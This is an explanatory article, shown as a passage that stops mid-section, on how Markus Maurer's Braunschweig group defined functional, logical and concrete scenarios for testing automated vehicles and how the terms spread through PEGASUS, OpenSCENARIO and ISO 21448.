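# Functional, Logical and Concrete Scenarios: Markus Maurer's Group and the Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Vehicles

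## Before 2018: why test kilometres were not enough

In the testing of automated vehicles, a functional scenario describes a piece of road traffic in words, a logical scenario describes it with ranges of values, and a concrete scenario describes it with fixed values that a simulator can run. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed these terms in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* as part of scenario-based testing. Engineers using this method pick traffic scenarios, vary them and check how the vehicle copes, instead of driving it on public roads until enough situations have occurred. Markus Maurer heads the Institute of Control Engineering at TU Braunschweig in northern Germany and earlier headed driver assistance development at Audi. Till Menzel and Gerrit Bagschik were researchers at his institute.

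Carmakers had a method for showing that a car with driver assistance was safe enough to sell, but it did not work for cars that drove without a human watching the road. The proposal grew out of this problem.

### Taking the driver out of the test

SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into numbered levels. At Level 1 (assisted driving), the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2 (partial automation), it handles both, but the driver still watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the system drives by itself and the human may look away, but must take over on request. At Level 4 (high automation), the system does not need a human to take over. Level 3 and Level 4 systems are meant to drive themselves only within their operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of road types, speeds, weather and other conditions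 their developers designed them for. A motorway pilot might have an ODD of dry motorways at up to 130 km/h, and its developers would not claim that it is safe in snow or in town.

Up to Level 2, manufacturers rely heavily on test kilometres. In *Die Freigabe des autonomen Fahrens*, a chapter on how autonomous cars could be released for production, Wachenfeld and Winner report that Mercedes-Benz covered 36 million of them before it released one generation of its E-Class. A single assistance system can take up to 2 million. Their example of an emergency brake assistant shows why so much driving is needed. Its first stage intervened only once every 50,000 to 100,000 km, and its second, more critical stage never triggered.

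Even 36 million kilometres is a small sample of what the buyers of a model will drive. In Wachenfeld and Winner's account, it sufficed because the tests did not have to examine driving ability. Test drivers showed that they could control the car in a set of example situations. Developers could assume that anyone with a driving licence would also manage the untested situations, because licence holders have travelled hundreds of thousands of kilometres as road users and have learned how other people behave. Without a driver, developers can no longer infer from a few situations that the car will manage all the others. Wachenfeld and Winner knew of no valid method for testing the same abilities in a machine.

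### 6.62 billion kilometres

They then calculated what it would take to keep the old method and drive further. The English version of the chapter appeared in 2016 in *Autonomous Driving*, which Maurer, Gerdes and colleagues edited. The chapter's calculation became the standard argument for scenario-based testing.

The baseline is human driving. In 2012 the German police recorded 3,375 fatal accidents over 709 billion kilometres, or one per 210 million km. Wachenfeld and Winner treat such accidents as independent chance events that follow a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k accidents is then

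P(k) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

where λ is the expected number: the test distance divided by the vehicle's average distance between fatal accidents.

A test that is too short can make the safer vehicle look worse. If an autonomous vehicle is twice as safe as a human-driven one and each covers 420 million km, the expected number of fatal accidents, λ, is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The autonomous vehicle then has a 37% chance of exactly one fatal accident, and the human-driven one has a 14% chance of none.

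Wachenfeld and Winner therefore require that a vehicle worse than human drivers have less than a 5% chance of passing. If passing means having no fatal accident, the test has to run for about three of the 210-million-kilometre intervals, because e^(−3) is roughly 0.05. But a vehicle exactly as good as human drivers would also pass only 5% of the time. To have an even chance of passing, a vehicle would have to be about 4.3 times as good as human drivers.

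A vehicle does not have to be as safe to pass a longer test that allows some accidents. Over ten intervals, human drivers would cause ten fatal accidents on average, and a vehicle twice as good would cause five. A vehicle only as good as humans would have about a 7% chance of causing five or fewer, and about a 3% chance of causing four or fewer. For the vehicle twice as good, the chances are 62% and 44%. Wachenfeld and Winner ask for a 5% chance for the first vehicle and 50% for the second, which fall between the results for four and five accidents. Their round figure is ten intervals, or 2.1 billion km on German roads as a whole. Driving is easier on motorways and fatal accidents are rarer, so one interval there is 662 million km and ten are 6.62 billion km, over 180 times the distance of the E-Class programme.

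*From Functional to Logical Scenarios* (Menzel, Bagschik and colleagues, 2019) later gave this number as the distance needed to prove, with a 50% chance, that a system is twice as good as a human driver. The original claim is more modest. If a vehicle is about twice as good as human drivers, a test of this length has a 50% chance of showing that it is no worse than they are. Showing that a vehicle is twice as good would require one that is more than twice as good.

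Wachenfeld and Winner call the exercise theoretical, and its assumptions can be challenged. They count only fatal accidents, but a comparison based on less severe accidents would need fewer kilometres because those happen more often. Society also does not always insist that a new risk be smaller than the old one. It accepts motorcycles, for example, whose extra danger falls mainly on the rider. Other simplifications make the figure too small. For example, the count starts again if the developers change the system. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, raises the same objection to mileage calculations in general, since any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. He adds that the accident rate of human drivers is hard to determine.

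The American robotaxi company Waymo had driven roughly 100 million miles (about 160 million km) with no human driver by December 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025). That is about a fortieth of the motorway figure, and Waymo collected it over years in service. The exact value of 6.62 billion km therefore deserves little weight, but it seems safe to conclude that no manufacturer can drive such distances before release and again after each change.

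Wachenfeld and Winner saw some ways out of what they called the "approval trap". Manufacturers could introduce automation in small steps and reuse functions that already had approval. They could also cut the number of test cases and move many of them from the road to test tracks and simulators. Wachenfeld and Winner acknowledged that this second approach lacked a measure that would let an engineer conclude from a set of passed test cases that the vehicle was safe. Leaving cases out also risks making the selection unrepresentative, and a simulated test is useful only if its models are valid.

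### The process that scenarios had to fit

Anyone who tests with chosen scenarios instead of kilometres has to say where the scenarios come from. The natural place for the Braunschweig group to look was ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Development under the standard follows a V-model. The left branch runs from the concept down to the detailed design, and the right branch runs back up through tests of increasingly large parts. Steimle, Menzel and Maurer (2021), in *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches*, name these test stages as unit, component, system and vehicle.

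Work begins with the item definition, in which the developers describe the system under development (the "item"), including its function, its boundaries, the environment it will operate in, the law that applies and its dependence on other systems. In the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) that follows, experts list the operating situations in which a malfunction could do harm. They rate each hazardous event by the severity of the possible injuries, the exposure (how likely the situation is to occur) and the controllability (how well the driver or other road users could still avert the harm). These ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how strict the safety measures have to be.

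The developers then turn the results into a functional safety concept and into technical requirements, which, unlike functional ones, are measurable. For example, "keep a safe distance" becomes a distance in metres. On the way back up the V, verification checks whether the system meets these requirements, and validation checks whether the vehicle as a whole achieves its safety goals.

Scenarios are used all along this path, in very different settings. In the HARA, experts discuss a hazardous event in ordinary language. For a test, ISO 26262 calls for input data and how they change over time, together with the expected behaviour and its permitted variations. Those data must not contradict one another, which is hard to ensure when many connected components each receive their own inputs. Menzel and colleagues use scenarios to keep the data consistent.

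### What the group already had

By then the institute had been working on parts of the problem for several years. In 2013, *Effiziente systematische Testgenerierung für Fahrerassistenzsysteme in virtuellen Umgebungen*, by Schuldt, Saust and colleagues, described a method for generating test scenarios systematically and running them in simulation. The example used throughout was an assistant that helps drivers through narrow passages in town, such as roadworks.

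They build each scenario up in four layers:

1. the road itself, with its geometry, lanes and markings, taken from the German guidelines for road design;
2. adaptations to the situation, here a construction site with barriers, beacons and yellow temporary markings;
3. the traffic, with the number, speeds, distances and manoeuvres of the other vehicles;
4. the environment, including weather, time of day and regional peculiarities.

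Every layer contains quantities that can vary, and together they allow infinitely many scenarios. Schuldt and his co-authors reduce the number with techniques from software testing. They first divide the range of each quantity into equivalence classes, within which they expect the system to behave alike, so that a few values can represent the whole class. Some classes contain invalid values to test whether the system is robust. Boundary value analysis then concentrates on the edges of a class, using every corner plus, for each corner, the neighbouring points at which exactly one value lies outside the class. For n quantities this gives 2^n · (n + 1) test cases, which is 12 for two quantities and 11,264 for ten.

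The values still have to be combined sparingly, because testing every combination of ten parameters with five values each would take almost 9.8 million runs. Using every value at least once takes only five runs, but misses most faults that occur only with particular combinations of values. Pairwise coverage, which the paper describes as more representative, combines every value of one parameter with every value of each other parameter at least once. In this example it takes a few dozen runs. It can still miss a fault that requires three particular values at once, but the method can also cover triples or larger groups with more runs.

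Schuldt continued the work until 2017 and developed the method into a "modular virtual test kit", as Schuldt, Lichte and colleagues call it in *Systematische Auswertung von Testfällen für Fahrfunktionen im modularen virtuellen Testbaukasten*. The kit aims to achieve the same coverage with fewer test cases. Schuldt never claimed that it would make real test drives unnecessary. Menzel and colleagues point out a more serious limit, which is that the method generates test cases systematically but includes no way to determine what coverage would be meaningful. Wachenfeld and Winner had left a similar gap.

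In 2015 Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues compared existing definitions in *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving* and found them vague or contradictory. Under one definition, a scene could last several seconds, for instance while one car overtakes another, so engineers had to decide exactly when overtaking ends. Ulbrich and his colleagues instead defined a scene as a snapshot that contains the stationary surroundings, everything that moves or could move, the states and abilities of the actors and observers, and the relations among all these. Such a snapshot can be complete and correct only in a simulation, because on the road it always reflects an observer's uncertain view.

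A situation is the part of the scene that matters for the vehicle's next decision, given its goals. Their example is a cyclist on a separate cycle lane beside an automated car that is approaching a junction. If the car is going straight on and the cyclist cannot leave the lane, the cyclist is part of the scene but not the situation. The cyclist becomes part of the situation if the car has to turn right across the cycle lane.

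A scenario, finally, is a sequence of scenes that develops over time from an initial scene, with actions and events linking one scene to the next. Ulbrich and his co-authors picture all possible futures of the initial scene as a tree, and a scenario as one path through it. Adding pass/fail criteria turns a scenario into a test case. The definition doesn't set how precisely a scenario must be specified, so it covers both a storyboard that fixes every detail and a loose instruction that all road users set off for their goals. Ulbrich and his co-authors noticed this, and remarked that early scenario descriptions might be rough and incomplete and gain detail later in development.

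The aFAS project gave the group experience with rough, early scenarios. The project dealt with an unmanned protective vehicle that follows roadworks along the hard shoulder of German motorways, a Level 4 system with a very narrow ODD. For the HARA, members of the group stored descriptions of the scenery and road users in a database, combined the entries by computer and added possible functional failures to find hazardous scenarios that experts might have missed. They published the procedure in 2016.

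A year later, Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer (2017) criticised this approach in *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles*. Many of the generated scenes were physically impossible or made no sense, because the database stored entries but not what they meant or which of them go together. It did not specify, for example, which operating mode the vehicle may use on an ordinary stretch of hard shoulder and which beside a slip road. The developers had supplied that knowledge as exceptions in the combination step. This was tolerable for one slow vehicle on the hard shoulder, but the group concluded that it would not scale to wider uses. They also concluded that hidden assumptions are a poor basis for a safety argument, since nobody can trace them afterwards.

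The word "scenario" did not yet have an agreed meaning. In aFAS it meant a description in natural language for experts to discuss, while Schuldt's method used it for numerical ranges and the simulator values eventually chosen from them. Software testers added further meanings. Steimle and colleagues found three in the test documentation standard IEEE 829 alone, one of which was a group of test cases. A safety expert and a test engineer could agree on "the scenario" while one meant a sentence and the other a file of coordinates, and there was no agreed way to get from the sentence to the file.

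In *Szenarien für Entwicklung, Absicherung und Test von automatisierten Fahrzeugen*, presented at a German workshop on driver assistance in 2017, Bagschik, Menzel and colleagues named this as an obstacle to using scenarios throughout the ISO 26262 process. Andreas Reschka, also of the institute, was a co-author. The work was part of PEGASUS, a publicly funded German project on the release of highly automated driving functions. The paper already contained the three levels that the English version presented internationally a year later.

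## The 2018 proposal and the first tools built on it

The three levels follow from the work that ISO 26262 demands. Menzel and colleagues went through the standard phase by phase, asked what engineers have to do with a scenario in each, and arrived at seven requirements:

- In the concept phase, experts must be able to write scenarios in natural language, using the terms of their field (C1). The description must also be semi-formal (C2), which in practice means an agreed and ordered vocabulary.
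- In system development, scenarios must contain ranges for the quantities that describe them (S1), in a formal notation that software can process (S2).
- In testing, scenarios must have a fixed value for every quantity, so that testers can run and repeat them (T1). They must be free of inconsistencies (T2) and efficient for a machine to read (T3).

No single notation meets all seven requirements. In 2018 computers had trouble with the natural language that C1 requires, and people cannot read the compact, mostly binary files that suit computers (S2 and T3). Descriptions for machines also need two forms, because S1 requires ranges of values and a repeatable test (T1) requires fixed ones. Menzel and colleagues therefore proposed one representation in words, one in ranges and one in fixed values.

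The conflict between ranges and fixed values is the more lasting one. Software can translate between text and data files, as the group's own tools soon did, but someone still has to pick values from the ranges. Bach, Otten and Sax had already proposed a single model-based notation for the whole process in 2016 and tried it on an adaptive cruise control for motorways. Menzel and colleagues cite this work but don't compare the two approaches in detail.

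### One scenario at three levels

Functional scenarios describe the road, the road users and the relations among them in words from a fixed vocabulary, and the description must not contradict itself. The system determines how detailed the vocabulary has to be. A motorway pilot needs terms for road geometry, other traffic and weather, while a pilot for parking garages needs terms for the layout of the building and can perhaps ignore the weather. Developers use this level for the item definition and the HARA.

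A logical scenario replaces each term in a functional scenario with measurable parameters and gives each parameter a range. It may also include probability distributions, correlations (lane width may depend on curve radius) or numerical conditions (an overtaking car must be faster than the car it overtakes). Engineers use logical scenarios in system development, where the technical safety requirements have to include the ranges over which the system must work. Concrete scenarios fix one value for each parameter and are the basis for test cases in verification and validation.

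Menzel and colleagues illustrate the levels with a car that follows a truck through a motorway curve:

| | Functional | Logical | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road layout | two-lane motorway | right and left lane each 2.5 to 3.75 m wide | both lanes 3 m wide |
| Road geometry | curve | radius of 300 to 900 m | radius of 500 m |
| Vehicles | car and truck, both on the right lane | positions along the lane, one from 0 to 100 m and the other from 10 to 110 m | truck at 80 m, car at 60 m |
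| Relation | car follows truck | truck's position greater than car's | truck 20 m further on |

The logical version also has a probability distribution for each range, which expresses how often the values occur in real traffic.

The example is deliberately small. A truck alone could have further parameters for its dimensions, weight and engine power. The example also gives neither vehicle a speed, so the condition that the truck is further on holds both for a car following it and for one about to run into it. The German version of 2017 had a fuller example, in which an automated car approaches slow-moving traffic in the rain. Bagschik and colleagues gave the car a speed of 80 to 130 km/h and a distance of 50 to 300 m, and the traffic ahead a speed of up to 30 km/h. They also included the size of the raindrops. In their concrete scenario, the car drives at 100 km/h, 200 m away from traffic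 moving at 30 km/h.

Without speeds or actions, the values for the car and the truck describe only how the scenario begins. In *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) point out that the definition leaves open whether a concrete scenario fixes only the starting conditions or the whole sequence of scenes. They call the first an attribute-level concrete scenario, which leaves the movements to models of the road users, and the second a trajectory-level concrete scenario, which specifies the scene at every moment. They assume that the 2018 definition means the starting conditions, since concrete scenarios are meant for testing.

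That reading fits the distinction Bagschik and colleagues had drawn between scenarios and test cases. In a scenario, at least the goals and values of all participants determine how they behave. In a test case, nobody knows beforehand what the system under test will do. The tester therefore has to add the system's required behaviour, which can come from the functional scenario or the item definition, and the test set-up.

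Suppose a motorway pilot drives the car behind the truck. Besides the input data and the expected behaviour, a test case under ISO 26262 needs an identifier, a reference to what the test is checking, the preconditions and configuration, and the environmental conditions. The concrete scenario supplies part of the input data. The tester still has to add, say, a dry road, a truck travelling at a constant 80 km/h and a car starting at the same speed. At that speed the car covers 20 m in 0.9 seconds, so a reasonable pass criterion might be that it stays in its lane and increases the distance to a stated minimum. Without such a criterion, the test cannot fail. Steimle and colleagues, who adopted the three definitions unchanged in 2021, report frequent discussions about whether these criteria belong in the scenario. They put the criteria in the test case, which allows the same scenario to be used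 in tests with different aims.

A logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones, so testers have to choose which ones to run. In a simplified example, both lanes always have the same width, which leaves four parameters: lane width, curve radius and two positions. Ten values for each parameter give 10,000 combinations. The truck must be ahead of the car, and if both positions use the same ten values, this is true of 45 of the 100 pairs, which leaves 4,500 combinations. With three values each, it is true of three of the nine pairs, which leaves 27 of 81 combinations. This condition removes between half and two thirds of the combinations, but going from ten values to three removes more than 99% of the valid ones. Menzel and colleagues refer to Schuldt's techniques for choosing the concrete scenarios.

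### Generating functional scenarios

The 2018 paper ended by calling for tools to generate functional scenarios and convert them into concrete ones. The institute was already working on a generator. After the experience with the aFAS database, Bagschik and colleagues stored their knowledge in an ontology, a formal description of concepts and their relations that both people and software can read. Theirs had 284 classes (kinds of things, such as trucks or hard shoulders), 762 logical axioms (statements about the classes, for example that a certain type of road has two lanes and a hard shoulder) and 75 if-then rules.

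The knowledge is organised in five layers, one more than in Schuldt's model:

1. the road, with its geometry and the way its parts connect;
2. signs, barriers and other equipment, with the traffic rules they express;
3. temporary changes to the road and its equipment, such as roadworks;
4. vehicles and other objects, with their manoeuvres;
5. weather and other environmental conditions.

Separating the equipment from the road lets the program vary the speed limit on one stretch of motorway and treat each variant as a different scenario.

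Other researchers had mostly used ontologies to interpret a car's surroundings. Sensors detected particular objects, and software used the ontology's general knowledge to infer what was happening. Bagschik and his co-authors instead started from that knowledge and derived every particular scene it permits.

Their program first builds every road that the ontology allows under the German motorway guidelines. A reasoner, software that draws logical conclusions, works out which elements lie to the left and right of each other. The program then marks out a chosen number of positions in each lane and distributes vehicles over them in every possible way. It drops duplicates, so swapping two cars does not produce a new scene, although swapping a car and a truck does.

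The reasoner infers from the positions what each vehicle could do next. For instance, a vehicle can change to the left lane if one exists and no other vehicle occupies the positions beside and ahead of it in that lane. The program discards combinations that are invalid or forbidden, such as a truck overtaking where a sign prohibits it, and finally varies the weather.

The program generated 1,016 scenes for three vehicles on a typical three-lane motorway in good weather. Most of the variety must come from the manoeuvres, because three interchangeable cars can occupy nine positions (three per lane) in only 84 ways. The program also generated 652 road set-ups without vehicles, with two, three or four lanes and different traffic rules. If each set-up allowed as many scenes as the first motorway, there would be more than 660,000 scenes with just three vehicles and one kind of weather.

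Bagschik and colleagues see the main advantage as easier review, since engineers can look for gaps in a few hundred classes and rules instead of reading the whole catalogue of scenes. This can catch errors in the rules that would otherwise appear in thousands of scenes, but anything missing from the ontology is also missing from every scene. The first version had large gaps. The third layer existed only as a concept, although roadworks had been the example in Schuldt's method and the purpose of the aFAS vehicle. Vehicles had no dimensions, so the program could not place two motorcycles next to one long truck. It also could not produce roads that deviate from the construction guidelines, as some real roads do. For this reason, the group recommended using the ontology alongside data from real traffic.

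To turn scenes into scenarios, Bagschik, Menzel and colleagues added an end scene to each start scene in *Wissensbasierte Szenariengenerierung für Betriebsszenarien auf deutschen Autobahnen*. Every manoeuvre implies something about relative speed. A vehicle that follows another drives at the same speed, and one that approaches another drives faster. The program moves the slowest vehicle forward by one position and the faster ones correspondingly further, then rejects the end scene if any paths collide. These speed differences also resolve the problem in the example of the car and the truck by giving "follow" and "approach" different meanings.

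In a first study with four vehicles and four positions per lane, the program generated 12,475 scenarios. The group checked 700 of them individually for correctness and completeness against the knowledge in the ontology. This check can show that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules describe real traffic. The rules describe normal driving. The collision check rejects crossing paths, and the rules do not produce unexpected actions such as a sudden lane change, which would be particularly useful in a safety test. Bagschik and colleagues reply that developers can add such cases by changing the rules, and that critical scenarios with short distances and large speed differences can arise later, when numerical values are assigned to the verbal descriptions.

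### From words to a simulator

Adding the numbers by hand took a lot of work, and people interpreted the same words differently. In 2019 Menzel and colleagues presented a converter that added them automatically for motorway scenarios. Its output was for the simulator Virtual Test Drive, which needs an OpenDRIVE file for the road, covering the ontology's first three layers, and an OpenSCENARIO file for the traffic and the environment.

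The converter first assigns each word the parameters that the file formats require. It then turns each manoeuvre, such as a lane change, into an action with a defined trigger, because OpenSCENARIO describes movement as a series of actions and the events that trigger them.

The parameters also depend on one another, and the converter records three kinds of relations. Arrangement relations describe where things are, such as which lane a car is in. Object dependencies link the parameters of different objects. For example, an approaching car has to be faster than the one ahead, and two successive lanes must have the same width where they meet. Parameter dependencies apply within a single object. For instance, the length of a hilltop curve follows from its radius and the slopes on either side.

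The converter then writes the two files. A simulator cannot run a range, so the converter gives each parameter a default value that satisfies the rules, and it saves the rules in an additional file for whoever later varies the values. Menzel and colleagues call the resulting runnable scenario and its rules the basis for a logical scenario. They left the selection of representative concrete scenarios to later work. The separate rule file mattered because the standard format did not include the relations between parameter ranges. Neurohr and colleagues report that these relations were left out because practitioners overlooked them.

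To check the road files, the group chose five scenarios that together used the entire road vocabulary. They inspected the geometry and drove a virtual vehicle along each road. Every road had only one section, so the check did not cover how sections join. For the traffic files, they compared six scenarios with the formal OpenSCENARIO specification. This comparison reveals missing elements but not whether the vehicles behave as the words describe, so the group also had to run scenarios in the simulator.

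They generated more than 10,000 functional scenarios for this purpose, too many to inspect by hand. They therefore defined nine test goals, each aimed at one part of the program, such as the calculation of starting speeds, and selected 30 scenarios to suit these goals. In each run they checked whether the vehicles started in the right places, carried out the right manoeuvres without crashing, and ended in the positions specified in the end scene, and they found that all 30 scenarios ran correctly.

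Menzel and colleagues wrote that this "formally is no evaluation". They had no metrics, and they had developed and tested the converter on the same set of scenarios. Thirty well-chosen cases are decent evidence that the main functions work, but they are under 0.3% of the scenarios the group had generated and give little indication of how often the converter would fail on the rest.

None of the scenarios contained a system under test. The simulator controlled every vehicle, so each one did what the description prescribed. An automated car makes its own decisions, and if it brakes when the description has it change lanes, the event that should trigger the next vehicle's action may never occur, resulting in a different scenario. Menzel and colleagues recognised that the files would have to provide for such alternatives. They had shown that the converter could turn a sentence into a running simulation,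 but not yet that the simulation could test an automated vehicle.

Menzel and colleagues also acknowledged that they had written the knowledge of how words become parameters and constraints directly into the source code, where it is hard to trace. The group had already criticised this weakness in its aFAS work. They wanted to move the knowledge into an explicit model, perhaps another ontology, especially before attempting city traffic. They also warned that a badly chosen constraint could exclude scenarios that matter.

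Language models can now do much of this conversion. According to *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025), a system called Text2Scenario turns traffic regulations and accident descriptions into executable OpenSCENARIO files without an intermediate structured description. Its prompts include examples and guidance from the format's schema to reduce invented content. This approach saves much of the work of writing rules for each word. However, a file that matches the schema has passed only the first of the group's two checks, and somebody still has to check whether the vehicles behave as the text says. Hand-written rules also have the advantage that an engineer can look up why a word became a particular number.

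### Knowledge or recorded traffic

The ontology and the converter follow what Menzel and colleagues call a knowledge-driven approach. It starts with guidelines, traffic rules and expert knowledge, produces functional scenarios and then translates them into numbers. A data-driven approach starts with measurements from real driving. Engineers identify the scenarios in the recordings, group similar ones and describe each group by parameter ranges, which gives them logical scenarios without first describing the scenarios in words.

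Several teams were already deriving scenarios from driving data. De Gelder and Paardekooper stored scenarios from real traffic in a database, fitted probability distributions to their parameters and drew new concrete scenarios from the distributions for simulation. Pütz and colleagues designed a tool chain to group recorded and simulated traffic into logical scenarios. Waymo reconstructed parts of its test drives in simulation and varied details such as the behaviour of other road users.

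Menzel and colleagues had three objections to relying on data alone. Sensors do not record everything, if only because their range is limited, so a reconstructed scenario may lack something that mattered. Grouping recordings into ranges also takes knowledge that the recordings do not supply. For example, measured speeds give a range for each of two cars, but someone has to add that the overtaking car must be the faster one. Most importantly, recordings contain only what the test vehicles have encountered. Varying the speeds in a thousand recorded lane changes will not produce a type of scenario that was never recorded, and nobody can tell from the data which parts of the ODD are still missing.

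A knowledge-based ontology can list a rare combination that no test vehicle has encountered, but engineers cannot tell from it how often that combination occurs or what speeds and distances are typical. It also omits whatever its developers did not think of, such as roads that break the construction guidelines. Engineers can find such omissions in recordings and then add new classes and rules.

The group therefore wanted to generate a broad set of scenario types from the ontology and add realistic values and distributions from measurements. Engineers could also sort recordings into the generated types to find scenario types missing from the data and recordings that the ontology didn't cover.

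This division of labour is convincing, but in 2019 it was still a plan. The converter took its default values from construction standards, physical relations and file format requirements, and used no recorded traffic. Even a combined method could not detect an event absent from both the recordings and the ontology.

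## From PEGASUS to standards and regulation, 2016 to 2026

PEGASUS, the project behind the German paper of 2017, ran from January 2016 to June 2019 with funding from the federal economics ministry. It had 17 partners, according to Galbas (2020) in *V&V Methods*. They used a Level 3 motorway pilot as their example. Speh, Brade and colleagues give the main questions in *PEGASUS*, the final report of the car parts supplier Bosch: how good must an automated vehicle be, and how can its makers prove that it is that good?

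The project's method combined expert knowledge and recorded traffic in logical scenarios. Galbas shows laws, standards and guidelines as one input, and data from test drives, simulators and accidents as the other. The partners derived logical scenarios with their parameter spaces and used metrics to assign recordings to them. They then added pass criteria, chose concrete values and tested in simulation, on proving grounds or on the road. The results went into a risk estimate and from there into a safety argument.

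### A cut-in, from storyboard to risk chart

Hungar's *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing of automated driving functions* (2018) followed one scenario through these steps, using numbers that were illustrative, not measured. The work came from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and was partly funded by PEGASUS.

The functional scenario is a rough storyboard in which a car approaches in the left lane, overtakes the automated car and moves into the right lane in front of it, behind a third car.

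The logical scenario gives ranges for each step. At the start, the automated car and the car ahead drive at 22 m/s (79 km/h), 33 to 100 m apart. The overtaking car is up to 30 m behind and between 1 and 45 m/s faster. It crosses the lane marking 2 to 20 seconds later. At that moment it is 3 to 12 m ahead of the automated car and between 5 m/s slower and 2 m/s faster. Further ranges describe when it is halfway across the marking.

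Testers then pick values from the ranges, run the concrete scenarios and look for critical ones. Hungar rates these with the three factors of the HARA and adds them up:

Risk ≈ Σ E · C · S

Here E (exposure) is how often an event occurs per unit of time, C (controllability) is the probability that nobody averts the accident, and S is its severity. In one example, a car joining the motorway at 85 km/h cuts in front of an automated car travelling at 130 km/h. With E = 0.13, C = 0.23 and S = 0.8, the product is about 0.024. (The slide has 0.239, apparently a misplaced decimal point.) A cut-in by a car that was hidden behind a truck has a product of 0.003, mainly because it is rarer.

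Each test run stands for a small region of the parameter space, so the sum approximates an integral over the whole space. Testers can use fewer runs where accidents are unlikely. The smallest gaps are the most dangerous but also rare, and in Hungar's illustration the risk peaks at a gap of about 9 m and a closing speed of about 4 m/s.

The total for all cut-ins becomes one entry in the automated car's risk chart, next to entries for following, lane changes, obstructions and weather. A second chart shows the same categories for human drivers. The automated car's chart has an extra entry for automation errors, such as a sensor that misreads the road. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had asked that automated driving cause less harm than human driving, so the automated car's total has to be lower than the human drivers' total even with this extra entry.

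Hungar also proposed a way to handle an automated car that does not behave as the scenario describes, a problem the Braunschweig converter left open. Suppose the car ahead changes lanes to avoid slower traffic. The automated car can either brake or change lanes too, and the rest of the scenario depends on which it does. Hungar writes a separate logical scenario for each choice and stops a run as soon as the car makes the other choice. This also helps keep the test cases from overlapping, which matters when their risks are added up. This approach makes the catalogue larger, and Hungar concedes that the rule for telling two logical scenarios apart had not yet been formally defined.

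Hungar writes that the calculation needs a reliable simulator, a complete test specification, and usable values for exposure, controllability and severity. Tests can measure controllability, but there were few valid data on exposure and only rough models of severity, and the test specification still had to be written. Bosch's team examined the weaknesses of the approach for the project and sorted them into "assumption coverage", "unfounded evidence" and "unused evidence". A risk figure based on poor exposure data seems a fair example of unfounded evidence.

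### Who gave what to whom

Later papers often credit PEGASUS with the levels. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) traces the functional, abstract, logical and concrete levels to the project. The abstract level cannot have come from PEGASUS, because it dates from 2021, two years after the project ended.

Functional, logical and concrete scenarios came only partly from PEGASUS. The Braunschweig group developed them while working in the project, and the 2018 paper acknowledges it. But Schuldt was already varying parameter ranges in 2013, and Ulbrich and his colleagues published their definition of a scenario in 2015, before the project began. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer contributed the names and the derivation from ISO 26262. Their work gave PEGASUS a common vocabulary for a method that required 17 organisations to exchange scenarios.

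In return, the project gave the group a motorway system to work on and partners who used the terms. It also helped spread OpenSCENARIO, the file format that the group's converter later produced. According to Neurohr and colleagues, the simulation company VIRES promoted the format in PEGASUS and a parallel project, ENABLE-S3, before the standards association ASAM took it over.

### Hazards without a fault

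ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but an automated car can also be dangerous when everything works as designed. In the cut-in, the radar might have no fault and still detect the overtaking car too late because its field of view is too narrow. Safety from such hazards is called safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO covered it in a preliminary document, ISO/PAS 21448, in 2019 and in a full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022.

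The standard divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Testing turns unknown scenarios into known ones, and improvements to the system move known scenarios from area 2 (hazardous) to area 1 (not hazardous).

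Whether a scenario counts as known depends on the level of description. Every developer of a motorway pilot knows the functional scenario "a car cuts in", and most will have defined parameter ranges for it. But they may not know that one combination of gap, speed and road curvature causes their radar to fail. In that case the logical scenario is known, but some of the concrete scenarios within it belong in area 3.

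The basic terms in ISO 21448 come from the Braunschweig group. Steimle and colleagues trace the standard's treatment of scenarios to the 2015 paper by Ulbrich and colleagues, and Neurohr and colleagues report that its definitions of scene and scenario differ only slightly in wording from those in that paper.

The levels have been applied less consistently. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, note that ISO/PAS 21448 uses logical scenarios in the test phase, where Menzel and colleagues use concrete ones. The difference may be partly a matter of wording, since testers have to choose parameter values under either scheme. But it affects what a test report means, because "the system passed the cut-in scenario" could describe one run or a whole parameter space.

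Engineers in industry adopted the levels mainly through their software. The early OpenSCENARIO format described only concrete scenarios. Practitioners who wanted more variety replaced fixed values with ranges, which version 1.1 supported. One car manufacturer used that version to write logical scenarios for an automated lane keeping system, based on the UN regulation on these systems. Starting from concrete scenarios and generalizing them reverses the order of the 2018 proposal, in which developers start with words and work down to numbers. Functional scenarios became informal descriptions and pictures for people to read, often without the fixed vocabulary that Menzel and colleagues had required.

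### Tidying up the terms, and adding a level

Steimle and colleagues tried to organize these terms in their 2021 taxonomy, arranging them along the development process and five phases of testing, from planning to evaluation. They advised against the common term "test scenario" because software testers use it for a set of test sequences, while automotive engineers use it both with and without pass criteria.

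Some of the changes were small but practical. The group's "dynamic elements" became "movable objects", because a parked car that will pull out later is not yet dynamic. An evaluation criterion now had to specify a metric, a threshold or scale, and the period in which it applies. For the cut-in, the metric could be the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. At a gap of 9 m and a closing speed of 4 m/s, it is 2.25 seconds. A tester might require it to stay at or above one second, but only while the automated system is in control.

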